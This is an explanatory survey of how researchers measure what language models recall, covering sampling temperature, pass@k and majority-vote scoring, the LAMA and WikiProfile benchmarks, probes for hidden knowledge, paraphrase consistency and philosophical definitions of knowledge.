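# What Language Models Recall: How Question Form and Sampling Temperature Affect the Facts They State

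## How a language model is asked for a fact

Factual recall is a large language model's ability to state facts from its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, without using a search engine or document. Researchers call a question asked under these conditions a closed-book question, and they usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (France, capital, Paris). The same model often gives the right object under one wording or sampling setting and a wrong one under another. Researchers disagree about which of those results measures the model's knowledge, and the disagreement depends on details of how a model produces an answer.

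### From probabilities to an answer

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* with the words "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four tokens. The network first computes a raw score, or logit, for each token: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the model produces an end marker.

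An answer of several tokens gets its probability as a product. For a question q and an answer a with tokens a₁ to aₙ:

P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

If a model is asked who wrote *The Origin of Species* and gives "Charles" a probability of 0.8 and then "Darwin" 0.95, the full name has a probability of 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. Each further token can only lower the product, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) therefore also compute a length-normalised version, the n-th root of the product, where n is the number of tokens. A correct answer can also take more than one form. "NYC" and "New York City" are both correct locations for the Empire State Building, so the probability of either string understates the probability the model gives to the right city.

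Temperature is a setting that reshapes the distribution before the program draws a token. The program divides every logit u by a number T and only then applies softmax:

P(token i) = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

At T = 1 the probabilities are unchanged. In the textbook example, T = 0.5 raises "all" from 0.44 to 0.59 and T = 0.1 raises it to 0.95, while at T = 10 the four tokens are almost level, between 0.23 and 0.27. Temperature changes the ratios between the tokens' probabilities but not their order, since dividing all the logits by the same positive number cannot reorder them. A token that is four times as probable as another at T = 1 is sixteen times as probable at T = 0.5 and twice as probable at T = 2. So a higher temperature can't move a correct token from second place to first. It narrows the gap between the two, but it also brings the wrong tokens further down closer to both. The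 second-placed token can even become less probable, as in the textbook example, where "the" falls from 0.33 at T = 1 to 0.26 at T = 10 while "that", in last place, rises from 0.08 to 0.23.

As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. In that limit, called greedy decoding, the program always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt always gives the same output. Greedy decoding does not always find the most probable answer. Suppose a model gives "New" a probability of 0.40 as the first token of a city's name and "Paris" 0.35, and after "New" it gives "York" and "Delhi" 0.50 each. Greedy decoding picks "New" and produces an answer with a probability of 0.20, lower than the 0.35 for "Paris".

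Companies don't always let users set a model's temperature. The documentation of LiteLLM, software that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists a non-default temperature among the settings that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rejects. A table in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix* shows similar restrictions for OpenAI's reasoning models. GPT-5.2, for example, accepts a temperature only when reasoning is off. Experiments that vary temperature therefore need models with downloadable weights, or commercial ones that still expose the setting.

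### Scoring many samples

A single randomly sampled answer depends partly on chance, so researchers often sample many answers to the same question and must then choose how to score them as a group. The two most common scores can differ widely.

The first is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the usual way to estimate it. One draws n answers, where n is at least k, counts the c correct ones, and computes

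pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible batches of k that contain no correct answer. With 10 samples, 2 of them correct, pass@5 comes to 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. The more obvious formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ, gives 0.67 here, and it is too low on average. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, apply the measure to closed-book factual questions, with up to 100 samples for each.

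Pass@k can be high even when a model rarely gives the correct answer. A correct answer with a 1 per cent chance on each draw appears at least once in 63 per cent of batches of 100. Chen and colleagues point out that the score is equivalent to letting an oracle that can check correctness pick the best of the k samples. Someone trying to learn the fact has no such oracle.

Majority vote does without one: it returns whichever answer occurs most often among the samples. In the notation of *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which used the method on reasoning problems, the winner is the answer a that maximises Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a), a plain count of matches. For numbers the count needs some tolerance. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, asked models for the areas of places such as lakes, grouped all sampled figures that lay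 within 5 per cent of one another, and took the median of the largest group. (The exact temperature mattered little to their system between 0.3 and 1.3.)

Their preliminary test shows the gap between the two kinds of score. They put 100 area questions to the base version of Google's Gemma 3 27B and sampled 8 to 12 answers per wording. The most frequent answer was right for 88 of the places, while the right answer appeared at least once for 95.

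### Base models, tuned models and the chat template

Like many models, Gemma 3 27B comes in two versions, base and instruction-tuned. A base model has learned only to continue text, from a very large corpus. Developers make an instruction-tuned model by training a base model further on instructions and questions paired with suitable responses, so that it follows requests and answers in a chat. The two versions are more alike than they appear in a chat window. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, explains that chat models also only continue a sequence of tokens.

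The chat template makes the sequence look like a conversation. It is a rule that turns a list of messages into one string with special marker tokens in it. When a user types "What is the capital of France?", the model receives a longer string. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, this string begins with a marker for the system prompt, followed by an instruction to be helpful, concise and correct, a marker for the user's turn, and then the question. The model's continuation of the string is the reply. Hugging Face notes that the markers can differ even between two models tuned from the same base model.

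Comparing a base model with its tuned version may change two things at once: the parameters and the text around the question. Khalil and Mourad separated them by giving the tuned model both the chat version of the question and the bare text they gave the base model. They concluded that the tuning itself caused the loss of recall they saw. Part of this comparison is impossible with some commercial models. According to Anthropic's migration guide for Claude Fable 5.1, a request that contains the beginning of the model's reply returns an error, so a user cannot give that model a partial answer to complete.

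### One fact in five forms

The Manchester band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The fact serves as an example in Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, a study that introduced WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions or completion tasks for each. A researcher could ask for it in any of these ways:

| Form | Text the model receives | Correct output |
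|---|---|---|
| Unfinished sentence | Oasis played their first gig at the | Boardwalk |
| Direct question | Where did Oasis play their first gig? | The Boardwalk |
| Multiple choice | Where did Oasis play their first gig? (A) The Haçienda (B) The Boardwalk (C) Band on the Wall (D) The Free Trade Hall | B |
| Reverse question | Which band played their first gig at the Boardwalk? | Oasis |
| Completion after several examples | The Rolling Stones played their first gig at the Marquee Club. The Sex Pistols played their first gig at Saint Martin's School of Art. Oasis played their first gig at the | Boardwalk |

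The unfinished sentence is the form closest to the text the model was trained on. WikiProfile extends it by giving the model the whole source passage up to the point where the object would appear, 116 words on average. A direct question asks for the same object without that passage. A multiple-choice question lists the answer among four options, so the model has to recognise it rather than produce it, and a blind guess is right a quarter of the time.

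The reverse question changes which entity the model must generate. Calderon and colleagues define the subject of a fact as the entity that comes first in the source text and the object as the one that comes later, so a reverse question reverses the order in which the model read the two names.

Few-shot prompting puts several examples before the text to be completed, to show the model what kind of thing should follow. Khalil and Mourad used it for all their relations. For areas, they gave five worked examples, one from each fifth of the range of sizes, so that the prompt would not bias the model towards small or large lakes. Such examples seem to help mainly by conveying the task and the format rather than by supplying facts. Jurafsky and Martin cite experiments in which examples with wrong answers still improved performance.

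### LAMA and the lower bound

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) began the systematic testing of language models as stores of facts. Their test, LAMA (for "language model analysis"), consists of fill-in-the-blank sentences. For each relation they wrote one template by hand, such as "[S] was born in [O]", then inserted the subject and left the object blank. They counted a model as knowing a fact, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence), if it correctly filled the blank in a sentence expressing that fact. The strongest model they tried was BERT, which, unlike a chat model, predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it.

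An answer counted as correct only if the right word outranked every other word in a shared vocabulary of about 21,000 tokens. The test was lenient in including only facts whose object is a single token, which avoided the multi-token products described above. The larger BERT model ranked the right word first for 32.3 per cent of facts in the main collection, drawn from the public database Wikidata. For one-to-one relations, such as a country and its capital, it reached 74.5 per cent. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, credit the paper with opening a field. They also fault the field's usual method of sampling questions and counting correct answers, because it can only uncover knowledge on topics the experimenter thought to include.

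Petroni and colleagues found that their choice of template affected the results, and that some relations had both better and worse wordings. They therefore argued that their scores were "a lower bound for what language models know". They compared a model to a conventional database that stores a relation as works-for and returns nothing to a user who types is-working-for, even though it contains the fact. One of their examples also suggests that the scores were a lower bound. When asked where the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born, BERT gave Rome and Florence the same probability to the precision reported, about one in six each. The correct answer is Florence, but Rome was listed first, so the model got no credit. Later work supported their argument. According to *How to Query Language Models?* (2021), other researchers raised BERT's scores significantly by querying it with a varied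 set of prompts.

However, the score is a lower bound only if every correct answer reflects knowledge of the fact, and LAMA's own results give some reason to doubt this. On the collection where BERT scored 32.3 per cent, a baseline that ignored the subject and always named the relation's most common object in the test data scored 22.0 per cent. Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might have learned which words tend to occur together without "understanding" the sentences that state the facts. The review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) describes later results that support this concern, including findings that BERT could guess answers from superficial cues in the wording or from quirks of the benchmark. A score that includes lucky guesses may overstate what the model knows on some relations and understate it on others.

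### Which result counts

A model may complete the sentence about Oasis correctly and then fail the reverse question, or it may name the Boardwalk in 3 samples out of 100 and some other club in most of the rest. Gekhman and colleagues point out in *Inside-Out* that it is unclear which output to evaluate, since outputs vary with phrasing and decoding. The word "knowledge" is also contested here, and Hu and colleagues write "knowledge (or beliefs)" to avoid the dispute.

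There are three views of what a model knows when it states a fact correctly under one setting and gets it wrong under another. The first is that models hold many facts they fail to state, so the correct answer shows that the model has the fact and the errors are failures to retrieve it. The second is that a model knows a fact only if it states it reliably, whatever the wording or direction of the question, so the errors are evidence that it does not. The third is that some correct answers are not evidence of knowledge, because they are guesses or result from the prompts, sampling and scoring that researchers used.

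## The view that models hold many facts they fail to state

It matters in practice whether a factual error occurs because the model lacks the fact or because it fails to retrieve it. Calderon and colleagues argue that missing facts call for more training data or a larger model, whereas stored facts that the model cannot retrieve call for changes to its later training or to how it generates answers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues add the safety concern that hidden knowledge could surface unexpectedly and reveal sensitive information.

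### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

A single output is a poor measure of what a model knows, so *Inside-Out* measures how well a model can rank all the plausible answers to a question. Take a question q, a set of correct answers (including paraphrases) and a set of plausible incorrect ones. Let S be any function that uses the model to give each answer a score. The degree of knowledge is then

K(q) = number of (correct, incorrect) pairs in which S ranks the correct answer higher / number of all such pairs

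The full definition averages this over every wording of the question. K is about 0.5 if the scores are random, and 1 if every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one. Gekhman and colleagues treat a K of 1 as full knowledge.

K depends on the choice of S, so the study compares two kinds of score. An external score can use only the probabilities the model gives to tokens. An internal score can also use hidden states, the lists of numbers that the network computes at each layer. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a statistically significant margin.

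Gekhman and colleagues tried three external scores. The first was the probability of the model generating the answer, and the second was that probability normalised for length. For the third, P(True), they showed the model the question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and took the probability the model assigned to the option "correct". Their internal score came from a probe, a linear classifier that uses a hidden state to estimate the probability that the proposed answer is right.

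One of their questions shows how the scores can differ. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Asked which company produces the Volvo B58, Google's Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
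| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The model is more likely to generate "Volvo" than three of the incorrect answers, but "Volvo Buses" is more likely than none of them, so K is 3/8. The probe ranks both correct answers above all the incorrect ones, even though the model would almost always answer "BMW".

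The study covered about 1,700 questions on four relations: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label and a book's author. Gekhman and colleagues chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess and each question has one clear answer. A person's spouse could be any of billions of people, whereas a capital city is one of only about 200. They tested three instruction-tuned models with downloadable weights: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. For each question they took the greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1, and had another model mark every answer right or wrong. A hand check of 1,080 of these marks put the marking model's accuracy above 99 per cent. In 64 per cent of cases the reference answer was not among the samples, so they added it by hand.

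Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 separate questions that the model answered correctly under greedy decoding. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model at temperature 2. If the correct examples had come from questions the model could answer and the incorrect ones from questions it couldn't, the probe might have learned to detect whether the model has any information about the subject, instead of which answer is right. They also removed overlaps with the test questions. For marriages, for example, nobody who was the subject of a training question was the answer to a test question, or the other way round.

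The probe gave a higher K than the best external score in all 12 combinations of model and relation. The average relative gap was 40 per cent, equivalent to a rise in K from 0.5 to 0.7. The gap ranged from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma, and Gekhman and colleagues leave the reason open. P(True) was the best external score throughout, so the models could often recognise an answer as correct even when they were very unlikely to generate it.

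### Answers that a thousand samples miss

For 56 per cent of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was correct. For 9 per cent of all questions, the model never generated the true answer, but the probe ranked it above every incorrect candidate. In 7.2 per cent of all questions, the model also gave the true answer a probability below 1 per cent. More samples at the same temperature would have helped little with these questions.

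Gekhman and colleagues also measured how much this lowers accuracy. Greedy decoding answered 21.2 per cent of the questions correctly on average, and majority vote 22.0 per cent. Letting the probe choose among the samples raised this to 23.7 per cent. When they added the true answer to the candidates, the probe chose correctly for 32.0 per cent. Most of the possible gain therefore depended on answers the models didn't generate.

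The same figures limit the claim, because the 9 per cent is only about a sixth of the 56 per cent of questions that had no correct sample. For the rest, the probe did not put the true answer first either, so the simplest explanation is that these fairly small models lack the fact or hold it in a form the probe cannot detect. The study also used one wording per question, although its definition calls for every possible wording, and it compared the probe with only three of many possible external scores.

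### What the probe measures

A probe may find a signal that is also present in the model's output. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did not, but the model answered YES every time. A probe separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with a score of 0.96, meaning that a randomly chosen valid conclusion outranked a randomly chosen invalid one 96 per cent of the time. The difference between the model's logits for YES and NO did almost as well, at 0.89. A strong bias towards YES had hidden the distinction in the model's answers, and correcting this bias, a single number, raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the logits shrank to 0.008. Villuri and colleagues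 conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output logits.

This supports the broad claim that models hold more facts than they state, but it leaves less for hidden states to explain. It does not account for the gap in *Inside-Out*, because a constant bias towards "correct" shifts every candidate's score in the same direction and leaves the ranking, and so K, unchanged. P(True) already compares two logits, and the probe still beat it in all 12 combinations.

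Another result from Villuri and colleagues is harder to set aside. When a model generates free-form answers, the usual setting for this research, they found that ten features of the visible answer text matched or beat probes that had access to hidden states. A probe might therefore learn what correct answers tend to look like. *Inside-Out* ranks candidates for the same question, which removes some of these cues, such as the question's difficulty. It may not remove all of them, because the added true answers came from a database and the other candidates came from the model, so they could differ in form.

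Some research also questions whether hidden states mark truth at all. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that they mainly show whether a model is drawing on stored knowledge, and that wrong answers produced by association can follow nearly the same internal path as correct ones. "BMW" for the B58 looks like an error of this type. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) describes earlier work in which predictors trained on several models' past answers did about as well as probes built for one model. This suggests that models have little special information about their own correctness.

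Knowing what a model was trained on helps to test whether probes detect stored facts. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, studied OLMo 2, a family of models with a public training corpus. They wrote multiple-choice questions from documents in that corpus and compared them with questions about events after the models' release. Without worked examples in the prompt, linear probes scored between 71 and 83 per cent on the material the models had seen and between 51 and 64 per cent on the rest. The probes' accuracy thus depends heavily on training, as it should if they detect stored facts. For subjects that occur only once in the corpus, probes reached 84 per cent while the models' answers reached 54 per cent. Because these figures come from different tasks, the difference between them does not show how many facts the models hold but fail to state. Ye and colleagues also dropped every unseen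 question that any of their three models had answered correctly even once in 11 open-ended attempts, which probably exaggerates the contrast between seen and unseen material.

### Correct answers among the likely tokens

Looking for unstated facts does not require a probe. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, looked at the tokens a model nearly chose. Asked for the capital of Washington state, a model may output "Seattle" while also giving "Olympia" a high probability. To count such cases they defined

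Hits@k = number of questions with a match to the correct answer among the k most probable tokens / number of questions

Tao and colleagues applied it to nine models, with questions drawn from DBpedia (a database extracted from Wikipedia), the film site IMDB and the book site Goodreads. For Llama 3 8B on DBpedia, they report a Hits@1 of 17.2 per cent. They give Hits@5 as 57.9 per cent in the text, but their table lists 48.3 per cent for the most popular subjects and less for the others. Hits@100 for the most popular subjects is 90.5 per cent, out of a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. They conclude that the model holds far more facts than its answers show.

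The matching rule makes the larger figures hard to trust. A token counts as a match if it shares three consecutive characters with the answer, so "piano" would match "Olympia". Among 100 tokens, some matches must be accidental. Shuffling the correct answers among the questions would show how many, but Tao and colleagues report no such baseline. Accidental matches would also make Hits@k vary less with a subject's popularity than accuracy does, a pattern they report and take as a sign that models retain obscure facts too.

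A second experiment provides better evidence because the models produce full answers. The prompt had told them to reply "unsure" if they didn't know. When a model did so, Tao and colleagues removed "unsure" and other uninformative tokens, took the most probable remaining token, and let the model continue. For popular DBpedia subjects, this raised Llama 3 70B's accuracy from 11.2 to 23.0 per cent, Llama 3 8B's from 9.8 to 13.6 per cent, and Mistral 7B's only from 16.5 to 16.7 per cent. Some models can therefore produce correct answers to questions where they would otherwise reply "unsure", but Llama 3 8B's 13.6 per cent is far below its Hits@100 score of 90.5 per cent.

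*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes one way a common token could overtake the correct one in the network's final step. That step, which turns the network's internal state into logits, can favour common tokens regardless of the question.

### Encoded facts and known facts

The strongest commercial models don't expose their hidden states, and many don't expose their token probabilities. Calderon and colleagues therefore built WikiProfile to work from a model's answers alone. It has one test for whether a model encodes a fact and another for whether the model knows it.

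The encoding test has two tasks. One is to continue the source passage, the form closest to the training text. The other keeps the passage but replaces its unfinished last sentence with a question, because a chat model may continue a passage sensibly without ever naming the fact. For each task Calderon and colleagues draw eight answers at temperature 1 and compute a grade:

g = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

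The grade leaves out answers that are only partly correct or cannot be checked. A model passes a task if g is above 0.5, and it encodes a fact if it passes at least one of the two tasks.

A model counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four questions asked without the passage. Two questions are direct and two are reverse, and each pair has one worded close to the source and one worded more naturally. In one item, about the Scottish band Love and Money, the passage names three musicians from an earlier band, Friends Again, and breaks off at "along with bassist". The correct continuation is Bobby Paterson. The direct questions ask for the bassist, and the reverse questions ask which band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again.

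Calderon and colleagues ran the knowing test twice, with and without thinking, which here means text that a model generates for itself before it answers. The results place each fact in one of five profiles. The table gives the percentage of facts in each for three of the 13 models:

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 |
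| Recall with thinking | yes | only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
| Recall failure | yes | no | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 |
| Encoding failure | no | no | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 |
| Inference without encoding | no | only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, among the strongest models at the time, encoded 98 and 95 per cent of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26 and 34 per cent, although they had encoded them. Thinking reduced those shares to 11 and 12 per cent. In their summary of the work, Calderon and colleagues describe such errors as lost keys rather than empty shelves. They also suggest that the right prompt might bring out some of the knowledge that *Inside-Out* could detect only inside a model.

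The test for knowing is stricter than the test for encoding, which produces part of the gap. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tasks, but as known only if it passes all four of the others. Suppose a model passed each of the six tasks with an independent probability of 0.8, with or without the passage. It would encode 1 − 0.2² = 96 per cent of the facts and know only 0.8⁴ = 41 per cent. In practice, a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the next, so the true effect is smaller. Calderon and colleagues chose this asymmetry because one success is evidence that a fact is stored, whereas knowledge should survive a change of wording or direction. But they may count a fact as a "recall failure" even when the model answers three of the four questions correctly, and reverse questions account for much of the shortfall.

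### Does the source text give the answer away?

The claim that these models encode nearly all the facts depends on how the passage helps them answer. It could help a model retrieve a fact it has stored, or it could narrow the options enough for the model to guess correctly. Only retrieval would be evidence that the model had stored the fact.

Calderon and colleagues took several precautions against guessing. The answer never appears in the passage. An automated pipeline proposed 33,709 possible answers and kept the 12,031 that passed its checks for being unique and hard to guess. The instructions for one check list "Iran" as an unacceptable completion of a sentence about the Strait of Hormuz, because the passage has already given the strait's name in Persian, and Vincent Price as an acceptable answer for the horror actor who speaks on Michael Jackson's "Thriller". Calderon and colleagues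 also switched off thinking in the encoding test so that a model could not work out the answer step by step, and raised the pass mark from 0.5 to 0.99, which with eight samples means that every graded answer must be correct. The strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts.

The stricter pass mark rules out lucky draws but not a confident guess, which a model may repeat eight times. The filter was also fairly tolerant. Its instructions accept "first modern Olympics" as the event for which a refurbished stadium in Athens hosted the opening and closing ceremonies. Another prompt accepts "Hot Country Songs" as the chart on which a country singer had 16 singles. Someone who had never heard of the stadium or the singer might guess both correctly. These examples come from the instructions, not the benchmark, but they show the standard the filter applied.

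Still, the smallest model tested, Gemma 3 1B, encoded only 14 per cent of the facts, so most of the passages cannot be so revealing that any fluent reader could guess the answer. Larger models may just be better at guessing. The most direct control would be to run the encoding test on facts that a model could not have seen in training.

Two studies of memorised text come close to such a control. In *FictionalQA* (2025), models trained on invented documents completed almost none of the invented documents held out of training, so a plausible beginning was not enough for them to produce the rest. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that seems to conflict with this. The researchers trained a model and collected sequences whose second half it could complete word for word. They then deleted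 those sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40 per cent of them.

The explanations that Liu and colleagues found make this less of a problem for WikiProfile. Some of the deleted sequences had near-duplicates elsewhere in the data, some shared shorter stretches with other texts, and some were predictable patterns such as counting. A model that learned a fact from a near-duplicate has still learned the fact. Only the predictable text resembles a guess from context, and when they also removed partial matches, the share of sequences completed fell to about 1 per cent. However, both studies tested long stretches of exact text, which are much harder to guess than a single name.

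The share of WikiProfile facts that models guess from the passage is unknown, so 95 to 98 per cent is best read as an upper estimate of what they store. But guessing would have to be very common to explain the whole gap between encoding and recall. For GPT-5, it would have to account for more than a third of the facts the model appeared to encode.

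## The view that knowing a fact means stating it reliably

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested the larger BERT model on the birthplace of Adriaan Pauw, a Dutch statesman from Amsterdam. BERT gave Amsterdam for "Adriaan Pauw was born in", Madagascar for "Adriaan Pauw is native to", and Luxembourg for a third wording that had the blank in "a …-born person". On the first view, BERT may well have the fact and have failed to retrieve it twice. On the second view, BERT doesn't know where Pauw was born, just as we wouldn't say a person knew if they named three different birthplaces for him and one was right.

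### Agreement between wordings

To measure such changes, Elazar and colleagues built ParaRel, a set of 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations. They started from LAMA's templates and added paraphrases from an earlier collection, from Wikipedia and from their own annotators. A fact whose relation has n patterns gives n(n − 1)/2 pairs of patterns, and

consistency = pairs of wordings that receive the same answer / all pairs of wordings

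Suppose a model is asked in four different wordings which network first showed *Seinfeld*, and it answers NBC, NBC, NBC and ABC. The four answers form six pairs, three of which match, so consistency is 3/6, or 50 per cent, although three-quarters of the answers are the same. Two answers of NBC and two of ABC would give 2/6, or 33 per cent. Four answers of ABC would give 100 per cent, even though all four would be wrong.

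A model can be consistently wrong, so Elazar and colleagues also report a stricter score that counts a fact only if the model gets it right in every wording. They limit both measures to relations with one correct object per subject, because two different answers to a question like "Which country borders Greece?" can both be right.

The models tested date from 2018 and 2019, so the results are dated, but they show how much a score can depend on the standard chosen. The larger version of BERT was the most consistent, at 61.1 per cent. It named the right object for 48.1 per cent of facts under LAMA's original wording, 65.7 per cent under at least one wording and 29.5 per cent under all of them. The test was easier than LAMA because the model chose only among the objects that occur with the relation. Consistency varied between relations, from 92 per cent for capitals to 44 per cent for owners.

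A baseline that always named a relation's most common object was perfectly consistent but only 23.1 per cent accurate. BERT also made consistent errors, such as naming Microsoft as the developer of Yahoo! Messenger in all three wordings, even though the correct answer is part of the product's name. The second view must therefore define knowing a fact as stating it correctly as well as consistently.

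### Current models

Newer models are still sensitive to wording, though the effect is much smaller on average than on individual questions. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, the strongest of which was GPT-4.1, on factual questions and mathematics problems. Another model wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers discarded any that shared too many words with the original or failed either of two automatic checks that the meaning was the same. They used deterministic decoding, so random sampling could not explain a changed answer.

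GPT-4.1 correctly answered 38.3 per cent of the questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, in their original wording and 37.4 per cent averaged over all wordings. Averages can be this close even when rewording makes many wrong answers right and many right answers wrong. Across all the tests, the grade for the original wording differed from the grade most wordings received on up to 23 per cent of questions, and up to 47 per cent of paraphrase sets contained conflicting grades.

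Some of those grade changes have little to do with facts that a model can state in one wording but not another. Factual questions were graded correct, incorrect or not attempted. GPT-3.5's grade changed on 21.8 per cent of SimpleQA questions, but it was right on only 9.1 per cent in the original wording and 6.8 per cent by majority vote. At most 15.9 per cent of questions could therefore have changed to or from correct. On at least 5.9 per cent, GPT-3.5 switched between a wrong answer and no answer. Some instability that ParaRel would count also leaves the grade unchanged, because two different wrong answers are both graded incorrect.

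Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, measured a more recent model, OpenAI's GPT-5, with deliberately difficult paraphrases. They trained a small model to reword questions so that the meaning stayed the same but another small model got them wrong. They then took the questions that each tested model had first answered correctly, and counted a failure when a reworded question led to a wrong answer and a judge model agreed that the meaning had not changed. The table gives results on PopQA, a collection of factual questions, with the more effective of their two paraphrasing models:

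| | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the original wording, % of all questions | 69.5 | 21.6 |
| Of those, wrong after one rewording, % | 8.3 | 36.5 |
| Of those, wrong after at least one of five, % | 17.6 | 80.9 |

If GPT-5's failures were random, with an 8.3 per cent chance for each rewording, it would have failed at least once in five attempts on about 35 per cent of the questions. It did so on only half that share, so its failures are concentrated on a minority of facts, and it states most of the others reliably. Counting only questions answered correctly in all five rewordings would lower GPT-5's score from 69 to 57 per cent, and Llama's from 22 to about 4. The second view therefore greatly reduces how much a small model appears to know, but has a fairly modest effect for a strong one.

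Ordinary rewordings would probably cause fewer errors than these. The design also starts from correct answers, so it counts only the ones lost to rewording. Faghih and colleagues found that models often answer a paraphrase correctly after missing the original question.

### What definitions of knowledge require

Whether a model knows a fact that it states only some of the time depends partly on how knowledge is defined, which philosophers disagree about. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) turns definitions from five philosophers into conditions that a language model could meet. Most of them require the model to at least believe the statement, which here means giving it high confidence compared with the alternatives.

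| Definition | A model knows a statement if … | Must related answers agree? |
|---|---|---|
| True belief (Crispin Sartwell) | it is true, and the model believes it, believes all that follows from it and believes nothing that contradicts it | Yes |
| Predictive accuracy (J. L. Austin) | the same probably holds for the statement and for the relevant statements that follow from it | Mostly |
| Justified true belief (Robert Nozick) | it is true, the model believes it, and there is a justification for the belief | No |
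| Intellectual virtue (Linda Zagzebski) | it is true, and the model believes it only because of a process that aims at truth | No |
| Knowledge as basic (Timothy Williamson) | it is in the model's store of knowledge | No |

A statement and its paraphrase imply each other, so Sartwell's definition covers every rewording. It also covers reverse questions, such as the one about Oasis and the Boardwalk, because their answers follow from the original statement. By this standard, BERT does not know where Pauw was born. Fierro and colleagues point out that LAMA does not meet the standard either, because it credits a model for one correct completion. Much research of that kind still relies loosely on Sartwell's definition or on Austin's.

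Full coherence is a demanding standard, however. In a small demonstration by Fierro and colleagues, Llama 3 8B answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs, and that mammals do not lay eggs. The researchers concluded that on Sartwell's definition the model does not know that platypuses are mammals, while on Austin's it does, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true most of the time. The model also passed their test for justified true belief, since it could explain step by step why a platypus is a mammal. Many people who know what a platypus is would give the same three answers. The second view requires only stable answers to the same question, a much weaker condition, so the platypus example does not count against it.

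The definitions that don't require agreement still exclude luck. For Zagzebski, a person who reaches the truth by accident doesn't know it, and an answer that changes with a synonym looks accidental. Instability is then evidence against knowledge, where for Sartwell it settles the matter. (Nozick is better known for another condition, that a belief should follow the truth through slight changes of circumstance. A reworded question is arguably such a change.)

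Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a third computer scientists. The virtue definition was the most popular with philosophers, 62 per cent of whom agreed with it. Among computer scientists, 57 per cent agreed with the virtue definition and the same share agreed with justified true belief. The groups split over true belief, with 52 per cent of computer scientists agreeing and 49 per cent of philosophers disagreeing. The survey did not explain that Sartwell's kind of belief has to be coherent, so these results don't show whether respondents think knowledge requires stability. When asked whether language models currently know anything, 34 per cent of computer scientists and 11 per cent of philosophers said yes.

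### The user sees one answer

A practical argument for the second view doesn't depend on how knowledge is defined. Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually reads one answer and can't see how it would have answered if the question had been worded differently or asked on another day.

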